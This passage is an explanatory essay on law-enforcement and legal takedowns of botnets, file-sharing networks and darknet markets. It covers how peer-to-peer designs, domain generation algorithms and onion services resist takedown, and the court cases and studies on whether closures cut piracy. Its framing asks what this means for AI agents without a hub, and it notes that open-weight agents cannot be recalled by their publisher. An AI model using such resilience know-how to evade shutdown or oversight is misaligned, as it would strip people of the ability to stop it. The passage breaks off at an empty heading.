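# Law enforcement takedowns of botnets, file-sharing networks and darknet markets, and what they imply for AI agents without a hub

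## What does a takedown remove from a network?

A takedown is a coordinated action meant to stop an online service or network from working. Since about 2000, courts, police forces and security companies have carried out takedowns against file-sharing services such as Napster, networks of infected computers, and illegal markets such as Silk Road. The simplest kind targets a hub, which is a server, company or person that the rest of a network cannot work without. Once the hub is gone, the remaining parts may be intact but useless, because they cannot find each other.

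People who build such services have adapted. Some now build decentralized networks, whose members find and serve one another without a hub, while others hide the hub. Following a single request from start to finish shows how much the designs differ.

### One request in four designs

Napster, a music-sharing service of around 2000, ran on a central index. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the record companies' suit, describes how a search worked. A user's software sent the names of the songs on that user's disk to Napster's servers. When someone searched for a title or an artist, a Napster server compared the words with the file names of everyone then online and sent back a list of matches. When the user picked a file, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the two computers connected directly, so no music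 went through Napster. But the trial judge had already found, in the *DMCA Ruling*, that the users' computers could not have made that connection without the Napster server.

A botnet is a set of computers infected with the same malware and controlled remotely by an operator, who may be a person or a group. In the most common design, each infected computer gets its orders from a command server, which it often finds by looking up a domain name (a readable internet address). The domain name system translates the name into the server's numerical address, and the infected computer then connects to the server. Companies called registrars sell domain names, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com.

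Authorities can exploit that lookup by seizing the domain name, usually through a court order to the registry or registrar. According to *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012) from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, the registry can make the name stop working, point it at a page with a legal notice, or point it at a machine that the authorities choose. The last option can produce a sinkhole, a server run by defenders to which infected computers connect instead of the operator's. Sinkholes are usually set up through domain names, according to *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), a guide from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that passes infection reports to network owners. The malware keeps trying to reach its operator, and defenders can use those connections to locate victims.

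Some operators counter takedowns with a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a changing list of domain names where the malware checks for commands. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had one as a fallback. Shadowserver (2014) reported that it produced 1,000 names a week across six domain endings. Defenders have to deal with the whole list, because an operator needs to register only one name that works.

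Computers in a peer-to-peer botnet connect to each other instead of to a command server. Each one keeps a peer list, which holds the addresses of other members. Sality, malware first seen in 2003, worked this way until defenders cut it off on August 31, 2026. CrowdStrike, the security company that led the technical work on the takedown, reports in *Peer Pressure* (2026) that each Sality computer checked every 40 minutes whether the members on its list were still online. Members also exchanged the latest orders, which were lists of web addresses holding more malware to download, so an order given to a few computers could spread through the whole network.

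Most infected computers sit behind firewalls or home routers, so they can connect to other computers but can't receive incoming connections. The peer lists therefore contain super-peers, publicly reachable members that relay traffic for many others and can be scarce. *SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), a study of the botnets active in November 2012, measured the larger of two Sality networks in two ways over 24 hours. A program that followed the peer lists from member to member got answers from 8,244 internet addresses, while a member planted in the network was contacted by 912,090. Neither figure is a count of machines, because addresses can be reassigned during a day, but the second is more than 100 times the first.

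A distributed hash table is a directory spread across the members of a network, so it needs no index server. Each member stores part of the directory and can route a lookup toward the member that holds the right entry. Computers in Storm, a botnet that appeared in 2007, used the current time to calculate the label under which the operator would publish new commands, then searched the shared directory for that label. File-sharing programs had dropped the central index earlier. *Gimme Some Music*, a 2000 article by two copyright lawyers in World Licensing Law Report, noted that Gnutella and Freenet kept no central directory and that this might make them harder to sue.

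The fourth request comes from a buyer on a darknet market. Tor is a network of relays that passes encrypted traffic along a chain, so that no single relay can see both who is calling and who is answering. An onion service is a site reached through Tor, which hides where its server stands. The Tor Project, which publishes the software, describes the steps:

1. The server picks three relays as introduction points and connects to them through other relays, so that even they do not learn its location.
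2. It signs a notice naming those relays and uploads the notice to a distributed hash table inside Tor.
3. The buyer's browser fetches the notice, checks the signature, and picks one more relay as a meeting point.
4. An introduction point forwards the invitation, and the server connects to the meeting point.

The connection between buyer and server passes through six relays. The site's .onion address is its own cryptographic key, so there is no registry that a court could order to hand over the address.

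The market that the buyer reaches is much more ordinary. Silk Road required every buyer and seller to use its escrow, as Christin's *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) describes. The market held the buyer's payment until the buyer confirmed delivery, then paid the seller. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a study of reputation in these markets, compares the arrangement to Airbnb, which keeps a guest's payment until a day after check-in.

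### Hidden and decentralized are different things

Tor conceals a darknet market's server, but the market still typically depends on one site, one operator and one pool of escrowed money. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) therefore classes most darknet markets as centralized. According to the survey *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions* (2020), a graph of their payments forms a star with the escrow address in the middle, buyers on one side and sellers on the other. Some operators have closed their own markets and taken the money, which shows how much these markets depend on that central point. The hard part for police is finding the hub, because a market that has lost its server and its escrow is in much the same position as Napster without its index.

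Peer-to-peer botnets have the opposite profile. Sality had no central server, but it was not well hidden. Any publicly reachable machine that gave the right replies could join as a full member without proving its identity, so researchers could join, collect peer lists and start counting its members.

The word "decentralized" blurs these distinctions, partly because people use it to mean different things. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, found no accepted definition across computer science. Their standard example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared AI model on their own data and send updates to one server. Researchers often call this decentralized, though every message passes through that server. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri propose that anyone using the word should say which part of the system has many centers and in what respect, such as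 ownership or authority. Machines in a hundred different places can all have the same owner. *SoK: Uncentralisable Ledgers and their Impact on Voting Systems* (2018) uses the term "political centralisation" for a technically distributed system in which one authority makes the decisions.

The Sality botnet passed messages without a hub, but its malware checked the signature on each new payload against a built-in key, and one operator held the matching private key. If that operator had disappeared, the infected computers would have continued to find one another, but no one could have signed new programs for them to run.

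A group of AI agents might exchange messages with no central server and still all depend on a single company's model. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Often the model runs on its developer's computers, so the agent sends each request over the internet, and the company can refuse it or close the account. Other models have open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download and run, and that the publisher cannot recall. Agents that use open weights do not depend on a company to run the model, although each agent still needs a computer to run on.

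### What the authorities can act on

Takedowns have four targets: names, machines, people, and the software on members' own computers. The operation against Sality hit several at once. While CrowdStrike worked on the peer lists, American agencies seized domain names linked to the botnet and agencies in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026). If those domains had been left alone, infected computers could still have fetched new malware through them.

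A domain name is a convenient target because the authorities can act on it without knowing where the server is, though they need a cooperative registry or registrar. To seize a server, they must locate it and then get help from the country where it is located or the company that hosts it. Arrests remove the operators, who are the only part of the system that can rebuild the rest. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that when several governments acted against four large botnets in March 2026, police in Canada and Germany pursued the administrators as well as the infrastructure.

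Acting on members' computers is the most intrusive choice, since in a botnet the members are victims. In August 2023 the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from infected machines under a US court order, as Shadowserver recorded. This was remote removal, which means deleting or disabling malware on other people's computers over the network. The Sality operation changed the malware's peer lists but left the malware in place, and CrowdStrike told owners that it was still active and that they should remove it.

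### What counts as success

A takedown may stop a service, stop the people behind it, or reduce the activity it was used for. Takedown announcements tend not to separate these three results, but none of them guarantees another.

The Sality takedown cut the operator off from more than 15,000 infected computers. But no one announced an arrest, and the operator remained unidentified and at large, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026). It is not known whether that person will build something new. Another botnet, Emotet, returned within a year. An international operation crippled it in the first quarter of 2021, and Shadowserver was seeing it again by the last quarter.

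A fall in activity is harder to establish because it requires looking beyond the service that closed. After a darknet market shuts, its heavier traders move to other markets or start new ones, according to *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19* (2020). This movement of users or sellers to another service after theirs is closed is called displacement. A seized server is therefore good evidence that one market has stopped, but very weak evidence about how many drugs people buy online. Estimating that takes months of sales figures from the surviving markets.

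### A network of 1,000 computers

Suppose 1,000 computers share files, and one of them holds the only index. Any two of the other 999 can find each other through the index, which makes 498,501 possible pairs. If a takedown removes an ordinary computer, the remaining 998 can still find each other, and only the files on that one disk are missing. If it removes the computer with the index, the number of pairs that can find each other drops to zero, although the other 999 machines are still running and still have all their files.

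If the network instead has no index and each computer keeps a peer list of 20 others, picked at random, the lists have 20,000 entries in all and each computer appears on about 20 of them. Removing any one machine deletes its own list and shortens about 20 other lists from 20 entries to 19. About 19,960 entries still work, and no computer is cut off. Searching takes more messages than it did with the index, which needed only one question and one answer. If every computer forwards a new query to everyone on its list, the query reaches 20 machines in the first round, a few hundred more in the second and nearly all the rest in the third, using roughly 7,000 messages.

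Assuming random lists overstates the network's resilience, though. If only 100 of the 1,000 computers are publicly reachable, all 20,000 entries point to those 100 super-peers, and each appears on about 200 lists. Losing one super-peer still cuts off no other computer, because every affected list has 19 entries left. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Europol made this point about Sality, saying that knocking out individual parts need not bring down the whole network. But defenders now have only 100 machines to target instead of 1,000.

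Defenders can also disconnect the computers without removing any. If they can overwrite all 20 entries on every list with the address of their own server, all 1,000 computers keep running but none can reach another. This is called sinkholing, which Rossow and colleagues define as turning a peer-to-peer botnet into a centralized network with the defenders' servers, or sinkholes, at the center.

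## Why could a court close Napster but not Gnutella or BitTorrent?

The music on Napster stayed on users' disks, but every search went through the company's servers, which numbered about 150 according to the *DMCA Ruling*. Users had to log on with a name and password, and the index listed their files only while they were online. Napster therefore had a live list of what its users were offering, and it could shut out any of them.

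### Control of the index

The record companies sued Napster in 1999, even though its users were copying the songs. American copyright law allowed this under two doctrines. Contributory liability applied to anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applied to anyone who profited from infringement and had the right and ability to supervise the infringers, even without knowing about particular cases.

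Napster's main defense was the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some customers used the machine to infringe copyright, but the Court refused to hold it liable for selling a product capable of substantial noninfringing uses. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit accepted part of this defense. It held that Napster was not liable merely because people could use its technology to infringe, and it criticized the trial judge for considering only the system's current uses and not its capabilities.

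But Sony's involvement ended when it sold a recorder, while Napster's servers took part in every search. The record industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, some of which were still available. Napster could find such files with its own search function and bar the people offering them. The judges treated the index as part of the "premises" that Napster had to police, comparing the company to the operator of a swap meet where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. They concluded that the record companies would probably win at trial under both doctrines.

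The trial court then issued a revised injunction that in effect required Napster to filter its index. As Judge Robert Beezer described it in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002), the record companies had to supply each song's artist, title and at least one file name that had appeared on Napster. Napster then had to keep searching its index and block every file containing that song. Its first filter compared the text of file names, so users could get around it by changing the spelling. Napster replaced it with one that analyzed the sound, and switched off file transfers while engineers installed it.

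Napster's file transfers stopped on July 2, 2001. *Judge orders Napster off-line* (Harris, 2001) reported that nine days later Napster told Judge Marilyn Hall Patel it could block more than 99 percent of infringing files, and she answered that it had to block all of them or stay offline. An appeals court lifted her order on July 18 in a two-sentence ruling, according to Pollstar's *Napster Can Go Back Online*, but the free service never came back. The Ninth Circuit upheld the shutdown order the next year. *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, reports that Napster settled for about $26 million and went bankrupt.

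Napster had turned off its own file transfers, so the court did not have to seize anything. Judge Patel only had to forbid the company to turn them back on.

### Searches that no company could stop

By then people were using networks where no company could have obeyed such an order. Two programmers at Nullsoft, a software firm owned by AOL, released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL withdrew the program within about a day, but people had already downloaded it, and other programmers worked out its message format and wrote compatible software.

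In a Gnutella search, each member passes the query on to its own connections. A counter in the query, typically starting at seven, drops by one at each step, and the query expires at zero. A member with a matching file sends an answer back along the same route, and the two computers then connect directly. A newcomer needs one member's address to join, and could find one in any of several public directories.

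FastTrack, the technology behind the programs Kazaa and Grokster, reduced this traffic by using super-peers, which its developers called supernodes. Each one was an ordinary user's computer with enough speed and capacity to index the files of the members connected to it. When it received a query, it searched its own index and forwarded the query to other super-peers if necessary. The software chose super-peers automatically, so the same computer might be a super-peer only some of the time.

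Film studios and record companies sued the distributors of this software in 2001. Grokster still used FastTrack, while StreamCast had moved its program, Morpheus, from FastTrack to Gnutella. Both firms gave the software away and sold advertising shown to people using it.

The trial court ruled for both companies in April 2003, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2004. MGM's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2004), the studios' request for Supreme Court review, includes both opinions. Both rulings depended on what the companies could do after receiving a complaint. The studios had sent thousands of notices of infringement, but knowing about a particular file made a company liable only if it could act on that knowledge. Neither company had an index from which it could delete the file or a login system that could keep the user out. Blocking a user's internet address did little, because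 most people got a new one each time they connected.

Judge Stephen Wilson, who heard the case in the trial court, wrote that if either company "closed their doors and deactivated all computers within their control," users could go on sharing with little or no interruption. Napster's network, by contrast, had stopped working when its servers shut down.

The companies also had evidence of lawful use. The band Wilco had released an album through file-sharing networks after its label declined to put it out, and won a new recording contract as a result. The studios said at least 90 percent of the activity was infringing. The Ninth Circuit said even the remaining 10 percent would mean hundreds of thousands of legitimate exchanges, which was enough for the Betamax rule to apply.

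Under this reasoning, companies benefited from giving up control. Wilson acknowledged that the two firms might have deliberately arranged their businesses to avoid liability while profiting from infringement, but he thought changing the law was Congress's job.

### Liability through intent

The Supreme Court ruled that the companies could be liable even if they could not have stopped any downloads. In *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the Court held unanimously that a company is liable for what lawyers call inducement if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that purpose through clear statements or other active steps.

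Much of the evidence came from StreamCast's internal documents. The company had set up a Napster-compatible service to collect the email addresses of Napster's users, and an executive wrote that StreamCast would be ready to capture 32 million of those users if a court shut Napster down. Its chief technology officer said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued," because that would bring publicity. There was less evidence against Grokster. It had coded its website so that people searching the web for "Napster" would find Grokster.

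Justice David Souter's opinion also relied on the companies' advertising revenue, which grew as more people used the software, and on the fact that neither company had tried to filter anything. These points counted because there was other proof of intent. The Court said a missing filter would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses. It left open whether Grokster's software met the Betamax test, and two groups of three justices gave opposite answers in separate opinions.

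The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that Grokster and the owner of Kazaa had agreed to pay settlements worth millions of dollars. StreamCast did not settle, and Wilson, applying the new rule, found it liable in September 2006. He then had to decide what to order StreamCast to do about a network that he had already found it didn't control.

### Software that people already had

StreamCast's attempt to comply shows how hard this was. Wilson (2007), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, recorded that the company added a filter to new copies of Morpheus in November 2006 and urged existing users to upgrade. It claimed that the filtered versions blocked 92.5 percent of copyrighted audio and video files by mid-January 2007. But it could not force anyone to upgrade, and only about a third of download sessions in December and January used the new software. Even if the company's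 figure was right, the filter stopped only about 31 percent of infringing downloads, assuming that people with old and new versions were trying to download similar files.

That figure was open to doubt. A witness for the studios and record companies downloaded every song in the Billboard Top 40 in December 2006, after the filter was in place. StreamCast had copied its list of blocked artists from the record industry's website, which named only those with gold or platinum records. The filter also recognized known files by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if someone trims one second from a song.

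The studios and record companies originally wanted an order to stop all infringement. Judge Wilson rejected this because no filter could achieve it, so the order would have put StreamCast out of business, according to Princeton CITP's *Grokster Case Lumbers On; Judge To Issue Permanent Injunction*. The injunction he granted let StreamCast keep the advertising revenue from old, unfiltered copies of its software, according to Foley & Lardner's *StreamCast Ordered to Filter P2P Software But Escapes Being Shut Down*.

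The company behind LimeWire, a popular program for using Gnutella, received a stricter order. It released the software in August 2000, record companies sued it in 2006, and Judge Kimba Wood found it liable in May 2010, according to AFP's *LimeWire file-sharing service shut down by US court* (2010). On October 26, 2010, she issued an injunction ordering the company to disable the program's "searching, downloading, uploading, file trading, and/or file distribution functionality," as quoted in InformationWeek's *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*. The two sides had negotiated the injunction's terms, but the record companies had not yet been paid. JURIST's *Record companies reach settlement with file-sharing site LimeWire* (2011) reported that they settled for $105 million in May 2011.

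Millions of people still had LimeWire on their computers. The company used a remote switch to disable the latest versions, but version 5.5.10 and earlier ones had no such switch and could still search and download. In November 2010 anonymous programmers released LimeWire Pirate Edition, a modified copy without the advertising, the remote switch or the links to the company's servers. FrostWire, which other developers had built from LimeWire's published code years earlier, was also still available. The injunction ended LimeWire as a business and disabled some of its software, but people using other Gnutella programs could carry on as before.

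### How BitTorrent split up the job

Bram Cohen, an American programmer, released BitTorrent in July 2001, the month Napster went offline. He designed it to distribute large files quickly. The publisher's software divides a file into pieces and calculates a hash for each one. Each downloader collects pieces from many members at once and uploads finished pieces to others, so the number of suppliers grows with the number of downloaders. The downloader's software discards any piece that doesn't match its hash.

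BitTorrent originally needed two kinds of server, a website called a torrent index and a tracker. People usually used the index to find a small torrent file, which listed the pieces of a film or song, their hashes and the tracker's address. The tracker kept a list of the members currently sharing that film or song. The downloader's software requested some of their addresses from the tracker and then contacted those members directly. Neither server handled the film or song itself, but losing the tracker could leave members unable to find one another.

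From 2005 developers added a distributed hash table that could do the tracker's job. Each member has a random 160-bit number, and each torrent has a 160-bit label calculated from its description. The members whose numbers are closest to the label store the addresses of the people sharing that torrent. To find them, a computer takes these steps:

1. It asks the members it already knows whose numbers are closest to the label.
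2. They reply with the addresses of members whose numbers are closer still.
3. It repeats the question until nobody can name a closer member.
4. The closest members send back the addresses of people who have the file.

Each round typically at least halves the remaining distance, so a lookup among a million members takes at most about 20 rounds, and usually far fewer. Sharers must announce themselves again periodically because the stored addresses expire.

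Magnet links made the torrent file unnecessary as well. A magnet link is a line of text containing the torrent's label. The software looks up the label in the distributed hash table to find members, gets the torrent's description from one of them, and checks that the description produces the same label. The website that published the link doesn't need to store the description or the address of anyone with the file.

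A distributed hash table can look up an exact label but not the words in a title. A user can't calculate the label of a particular copy of a film from the film's name, so somebody has to publish a list that matches titles to labels. BitTorrent left this part of Napster's job to websites, which became the targets of police and copyright owners.

### Raids on the indexes

The Pirate Bay, a Swedish torrent index founded in 2003, survived repeated attempts to close it. Swedish police seized its servers on May 31, 2006, but it was back online within about three days. In April 2009 a Stockholm court convicted four men for their roles in the site, but it stayed online. That November its operators closed their tracker, saying that the distributed hash table had made it unnecessary, and in early 2012 they switched from torrent files to magnet links.

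The switch made the site very easy to copy. A user published about 1.6 million of its magnet links in a compressed file of 90 megabytes. A magnet link still works years later, as long as someone is sharing the file. Copying Napster's index would not have kept Napster running, because the index listed only the users who were online at that moment and a copy would have been out of date within hours.

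Police raided The Pirate Bay again on December 9, 2014, and this time it was offline for more than seven weeks. While it was down, the operators of another index put a copy of its listings online and published software that let other people launch their own copies. In May 2015, a Swedish court ordered two of The Pirate Bay's domain names seized, and the site moved to domain names with other countries' endings.

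A lawsuit in the United States closed isoHunt, a torrent index that Gary Fung ran from Canada. The Ninth Circuit held in March 2013 that he had induced copyright infringement, and in October he agreed to shut the site and accept a judgment of $110 million. Within weeks, people with no connection to him opened a lookalike at a similar address.

KickassTorrents was one of the most visited torrent indexes in July 2016, when Polish police arrested its alleged owner, Artem Vaulin, at the request of American prosecutors. The prosecutors also obtained orders to seize the site's domain names. Copies of the site appeared within days, and former staff members opened a replacement that December.

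A copied index doesn't fully replace the original, though. It keeps the old links but may lose the people who uploaded new files and the moderators who removed fakes and malware. Users also had to work out which copies to trust, and criminals could set up their own. The raids made searching less convenient and less safe, at least for a time, but that doesn't show that they reduced copying.

### What remained central

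Removing the company's index did not remove every central function. The table compares where four of them were in each design.

| Function | Napster | Grokster on FastTrack | LimeWire on Gnutella | BitTorrent with magnet links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Company servers | Super-peers | Members | Index websites |
| First contact with the network | Company servers | Starting list of super-peers run by Kazaa's owner | Several public directories | Known starting computers or trackers |
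| Software | One company | Kazaa's owner | Many developers | Many developers |
| Income | None yet | Advertising | Advertising and a paid version | Advertising on the indexes |

Control of the software could be as powerful as control of an index. In early 2002, StreamCast's program, Morpheus, still used FastTrack, and StreamCast was in a licensing dispute with the technology's owners. The owners sent an upgrade to the other FastTrack programs but not to Morpheus, whose users could then connect only to people who had not installed it. StreamCast had to move to Gnutella, which nobody owned. A private company had cut Morpheus users off from a decentralized network, which the studios' lawsuit had not done.

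Investigators could trace payments even when the files left no trail. American investigators looking into KickassTorrents posed as an advertiser and received bank account details for payment. They also found that the same internet address had been used for an iTunes purchase and to log in to the site's Facebook page. Prosecutors estimated the site's advertising income at between $12.5 million and $22.3 million a year. A torrent index needs very little storage, but an owner who wants to earn that much from it has to deal with advertisers and banks.

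Search could have been decentralized too. Gnutella had done it from the start, and Tribler, a BitTorrent program from Delft University of Technology, let users search one another's listings without a website. But most people kept using websites, the most vulnerable part of BitTorrent, largely because they were faster and had comments warning about bad files.

### Did the law fail?

Copyright law mostly failed against the decentralized networks themselves. No court order shut down Gnutella or BitTorrent, and no one could have carried out such an order. The cases were also slow. Six years passed between the first suit against Grokster and StreamCast and the 2007 injunction, and LimeWire had been available for ten years when Wood ordered it disabled.

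Napster, Grokster, Kazaa's owner, StreamCast and LimeWire all ended up paying or under court orders. Decentralization did not protect any of them once the Supreme Court had ruled that intent to promote infringement was enough to make a distributor liable. It is hard to name a large American company that has since tried to build a business on unlicensed file sharing. In November 2005, BitTorrent creator Bram Cohen's company agreed with the film industry to remove links to pirated films from its search engine.

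The law probably influenced the technology as well. After Napster, a company that kept an index risked a lawsuit, so designs without one looked safer. But giving up control also left StreamCast unable to filter its network when it later had a reason to. The legal incentive and the loss of control both made later takedowns harder.

### From software makers to internet providers

People who share files through BitTorrent may have no company in common, but each needs an internet provider. In its 2004 Grokster opinion, the Ninth Circuit suggested that an access provider might be liable if it learned of a specific infringement and failed to cut off access. Sony and other music companies used this theory to sue Cox Communications, an American provider with millions of subscribers. They had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices beforehand, according to TAG Alliances' *Muddied Harbors*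 (2026), and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

An appeals court rejected the finding of vicarious liability but upheld contributory liability, and ordered a new calculation of damages. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the contributory finding on March 25, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, this intent can be proved only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing was not enough to make it liable.

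Ochoa concluded in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority, in clearing the internet provider Cox, had also seemingly dropped the older test of knowledge plus material contribution, which the Ninth Circuit had used against Napster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept that test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

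Record companies would therefore find it harder to hold a new Napster contributorily liable than the old one, unless they could prove intent. The Supreme Court's ruling in Cox concerned only contributory liability, so they could still argue vicarious liability. Their argument would be that the company profits from its users and can search the index and close accounts.

Copyright owners can still sue the people who share files, or an index owner who promotes piracy. Some countries outside the United States also let them get court orders against internet providers without proving that the provider did anything wrong. In 2012, for example, the High Court in London ordered large British providers to block The Pirate Bay. In the United States, a volunteer who publishes a BitTorrent program with ordinary lawful uses, and does not encourage anyone to infringe, is now unlikely to be held liable for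 contributory infringement.

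## Did closing file-sharing services reduce copying?

Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half between 1999, when Napster appeared, and 2009, even though Napster and Grokster had closed by then. The closures may still have helped, since revenue might have fallen further without them. A recovery would be just as hard to interpret, because legal services and new enforcement often began within months of each other. Apple opened its iTunes music store in April 2003, and the American record industry began suing individual file sharers that September. Spotify launched in Sweden six months before a tougher Swedish copyright law took effect in April 2009. Netflix came to Britain in January 2012, the same month that American authorities closed Megaupload, one of the largest sources of pirated films.

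Researchers therefore compare people, films or countries that a closure affected more with those it affected less. If legal services were growing everywhere, that growth should appear in both groups, and any remaining difference is the estimated effect of the closure. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the closure.

### Megaupload and film sales

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a website where users stored files and shared links to them. It held about 25 million gigabytes, much of it pirated film and television. Unlike a torrent index, it kept the files on its own servers, so they went offline when the U.S. Department of Justice seized those servers on January 19, 2012.

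Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared weekly digital film sales and rentals from three major studios across 12 countries where Megaupload's popularity had differed widely. In December 2011, nearly 17 percent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its streaming site, Megavideo, against less than 2 percent in the United States. After the closure, sales grew faster in the countries where more people had used Megaupload. Each extra percentage point of users was associated with 2.5 to 3.3 percent more sales. Danaher and Smith estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over 18 weeks. They found no such pattern in the same comparison a year later, when nothing had closed.

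The gain was at most about 66,000 extra purchases and rentals a week, which is small next to the roughly 24 million monthly visitors that the two sites had drawn in the same countries. Other studios' films would add to that number, but most former users must have done something other than buy or rent more films, and the sales data don't show whether they pirated films elsewhere. Netflix's arrival may also have distorted the result. Britain was one of the countries with few Megaupload users, so if new Netflix subscribers there bought fewer films, the comparison would overstate the closure's effect.

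The closure may have affected cinemas differently. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, followed 308 films in 14 countries and compared those that a popular link site had listed as available on Megavideo with those it had not. On average, the closure reduced box-office revenue. Films that opened on the most screens gained relative to medium-sized releases, while those that opened on the fewest lost. Peukert and colleagues suggest that people who watch a pirated copy tell others about the film, which matters more to a small film than to a blockbuster with a large advertising budget.

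The estimated effect is a 273 percent gain for the widest releases (plausible range 47 to 843 percent) and an 85 percent loss for the narrowest (4 to 98 percent). These ranges are so wide that the estimates are evidence, at most, of whether each group gained or lost.

### What kino.to's users did next

Kino.to was a German streaming site that mostly linked to films on other companies' servers. Police seized it on June 8, 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used the browsing records of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Almost nobody in France, Italy or Britain used kino.to, so those three countries served as the comparison group.

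Kino.to had been receiving 79 percent of German visits to unlicensed streaming sites, yet after it closed, total visits to such sites fell by only 4.5 percent relative to the other countries. Visits by people who had used kino.to fell by 27 percent, with the steepest drop in the first five weeks. Aguiar and colleagues found no overall sign that these people turned to cinemas, legal online services or DVDs.

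An existing rival and a newcomer, kinoX.to, each ended up with about a third of the traffic, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. A second raid would have had to target several sites to have the same reach.

Press coverage may have led more people to the replacement sites. People who had never used kino.to but read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named other sites or said viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people in the sample fit this description, so the finding needs to be tested on a larger sample.

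Two things probably explain why this closure did less for legal sales than Megaupload's. The films remained online, so a replacement for kino.to needed only a new set of links, much like the copies of The Pirate Bay. Germans also had few legal alternatives in 2011. They couldn't subscribe to a service like Netflix, and digital sales and rentals made up less than 4 percent of the home video market.

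### Blocking one site or many

British courts ordered the largest internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The sites and the films stayed online, but the providers stopped translating the sites' domain names into addresses. Customers could get around this with a VPN, which routes traffic through another computer, often in another country.

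*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied all three rounds using records from a company that tracks volunteers' browsing. Nearly everyone in Britain faced the same blocks, so the study compared people by how often they had visited the sites beforehand, since a block that has an effect should change heavy users' habits more than light users'. Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 percent or more each time, but the effects beyond those sites differed between rounds.

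| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Rose at torrent sites | Rose | No lasting increase |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell at cyberlockers, not at torrent sites | Rose | Up 8 percent |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell | No clear change | Up 7 to 12 percent |

The percentages cover people who had used the blocked sites. For 2014, they amount to about one extra visit to a legal service per person every four to six months. The 2013 result is less certain because the tracking company released data for only ten groups of users, not for individuals. Each round of data ended three months after the blocks. The center that produced the research receives money from the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, although Danaher and colleagues say nobody outside the team had any control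 over the research.

They think the larger blocks worked by making piracy less convenient. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 may have to try unfamiliar sites that could carry malware. Fear of the law explains the 2013 figures less well, because frightened users should have avoided every kind of pirate site. Visits fell only at the cyberlockers, which had been getting visitors from the blocked link sites.

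But the rounds differed in more than the number of sites. Netflix had been in Britain for four months when providers blocked The Pirate Bay, and for almost three years when they blocked the 53 sites. Blocking 53 sites in early 2012 might also have done little for legal services, because fewer people had one to turn to.

### Suing and warning users

The American record industry pursued about 35,000 people for file sharing between 2003 and 2008, when it announced it would stop bringing mass lawsuits. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, went to trial, and in 2007 a jury awarded the record companies $222,000 over 24 songs.

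A 2006 study by Bhattacharjee and co-authors, which Danaher and colleagues summarize, found that people shared fewer infringing files after the industry publicized its legal threats. But most of the material stayed available, as one would expect when many people share the same songs.

Under France's 2009 graduated-response law, known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it, internet subscribers got warnings for their first two offenses and risked a penalty such as losing internet access for the third. Danaher, Smith and two co-authors estimated that the law raised digital music sales by about 25 percent. Sweden's 2009 law made it easier for copyright owners to take file sharers to court. Music sales there rose by 36 percent for six months, then returned to normal when enforcement proved lax.

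Aguiar and colleagues say the French gain also shrank after six months. France abolished disconnection as a penalty in 2013. Films did not benefit even at first. A study of graduated-response laws in six countries found no increase in box-office revenue. The threat of punishment seems to have deterred some music listeners while they took it seriously.

### Better legal services or more troublesome piracy?

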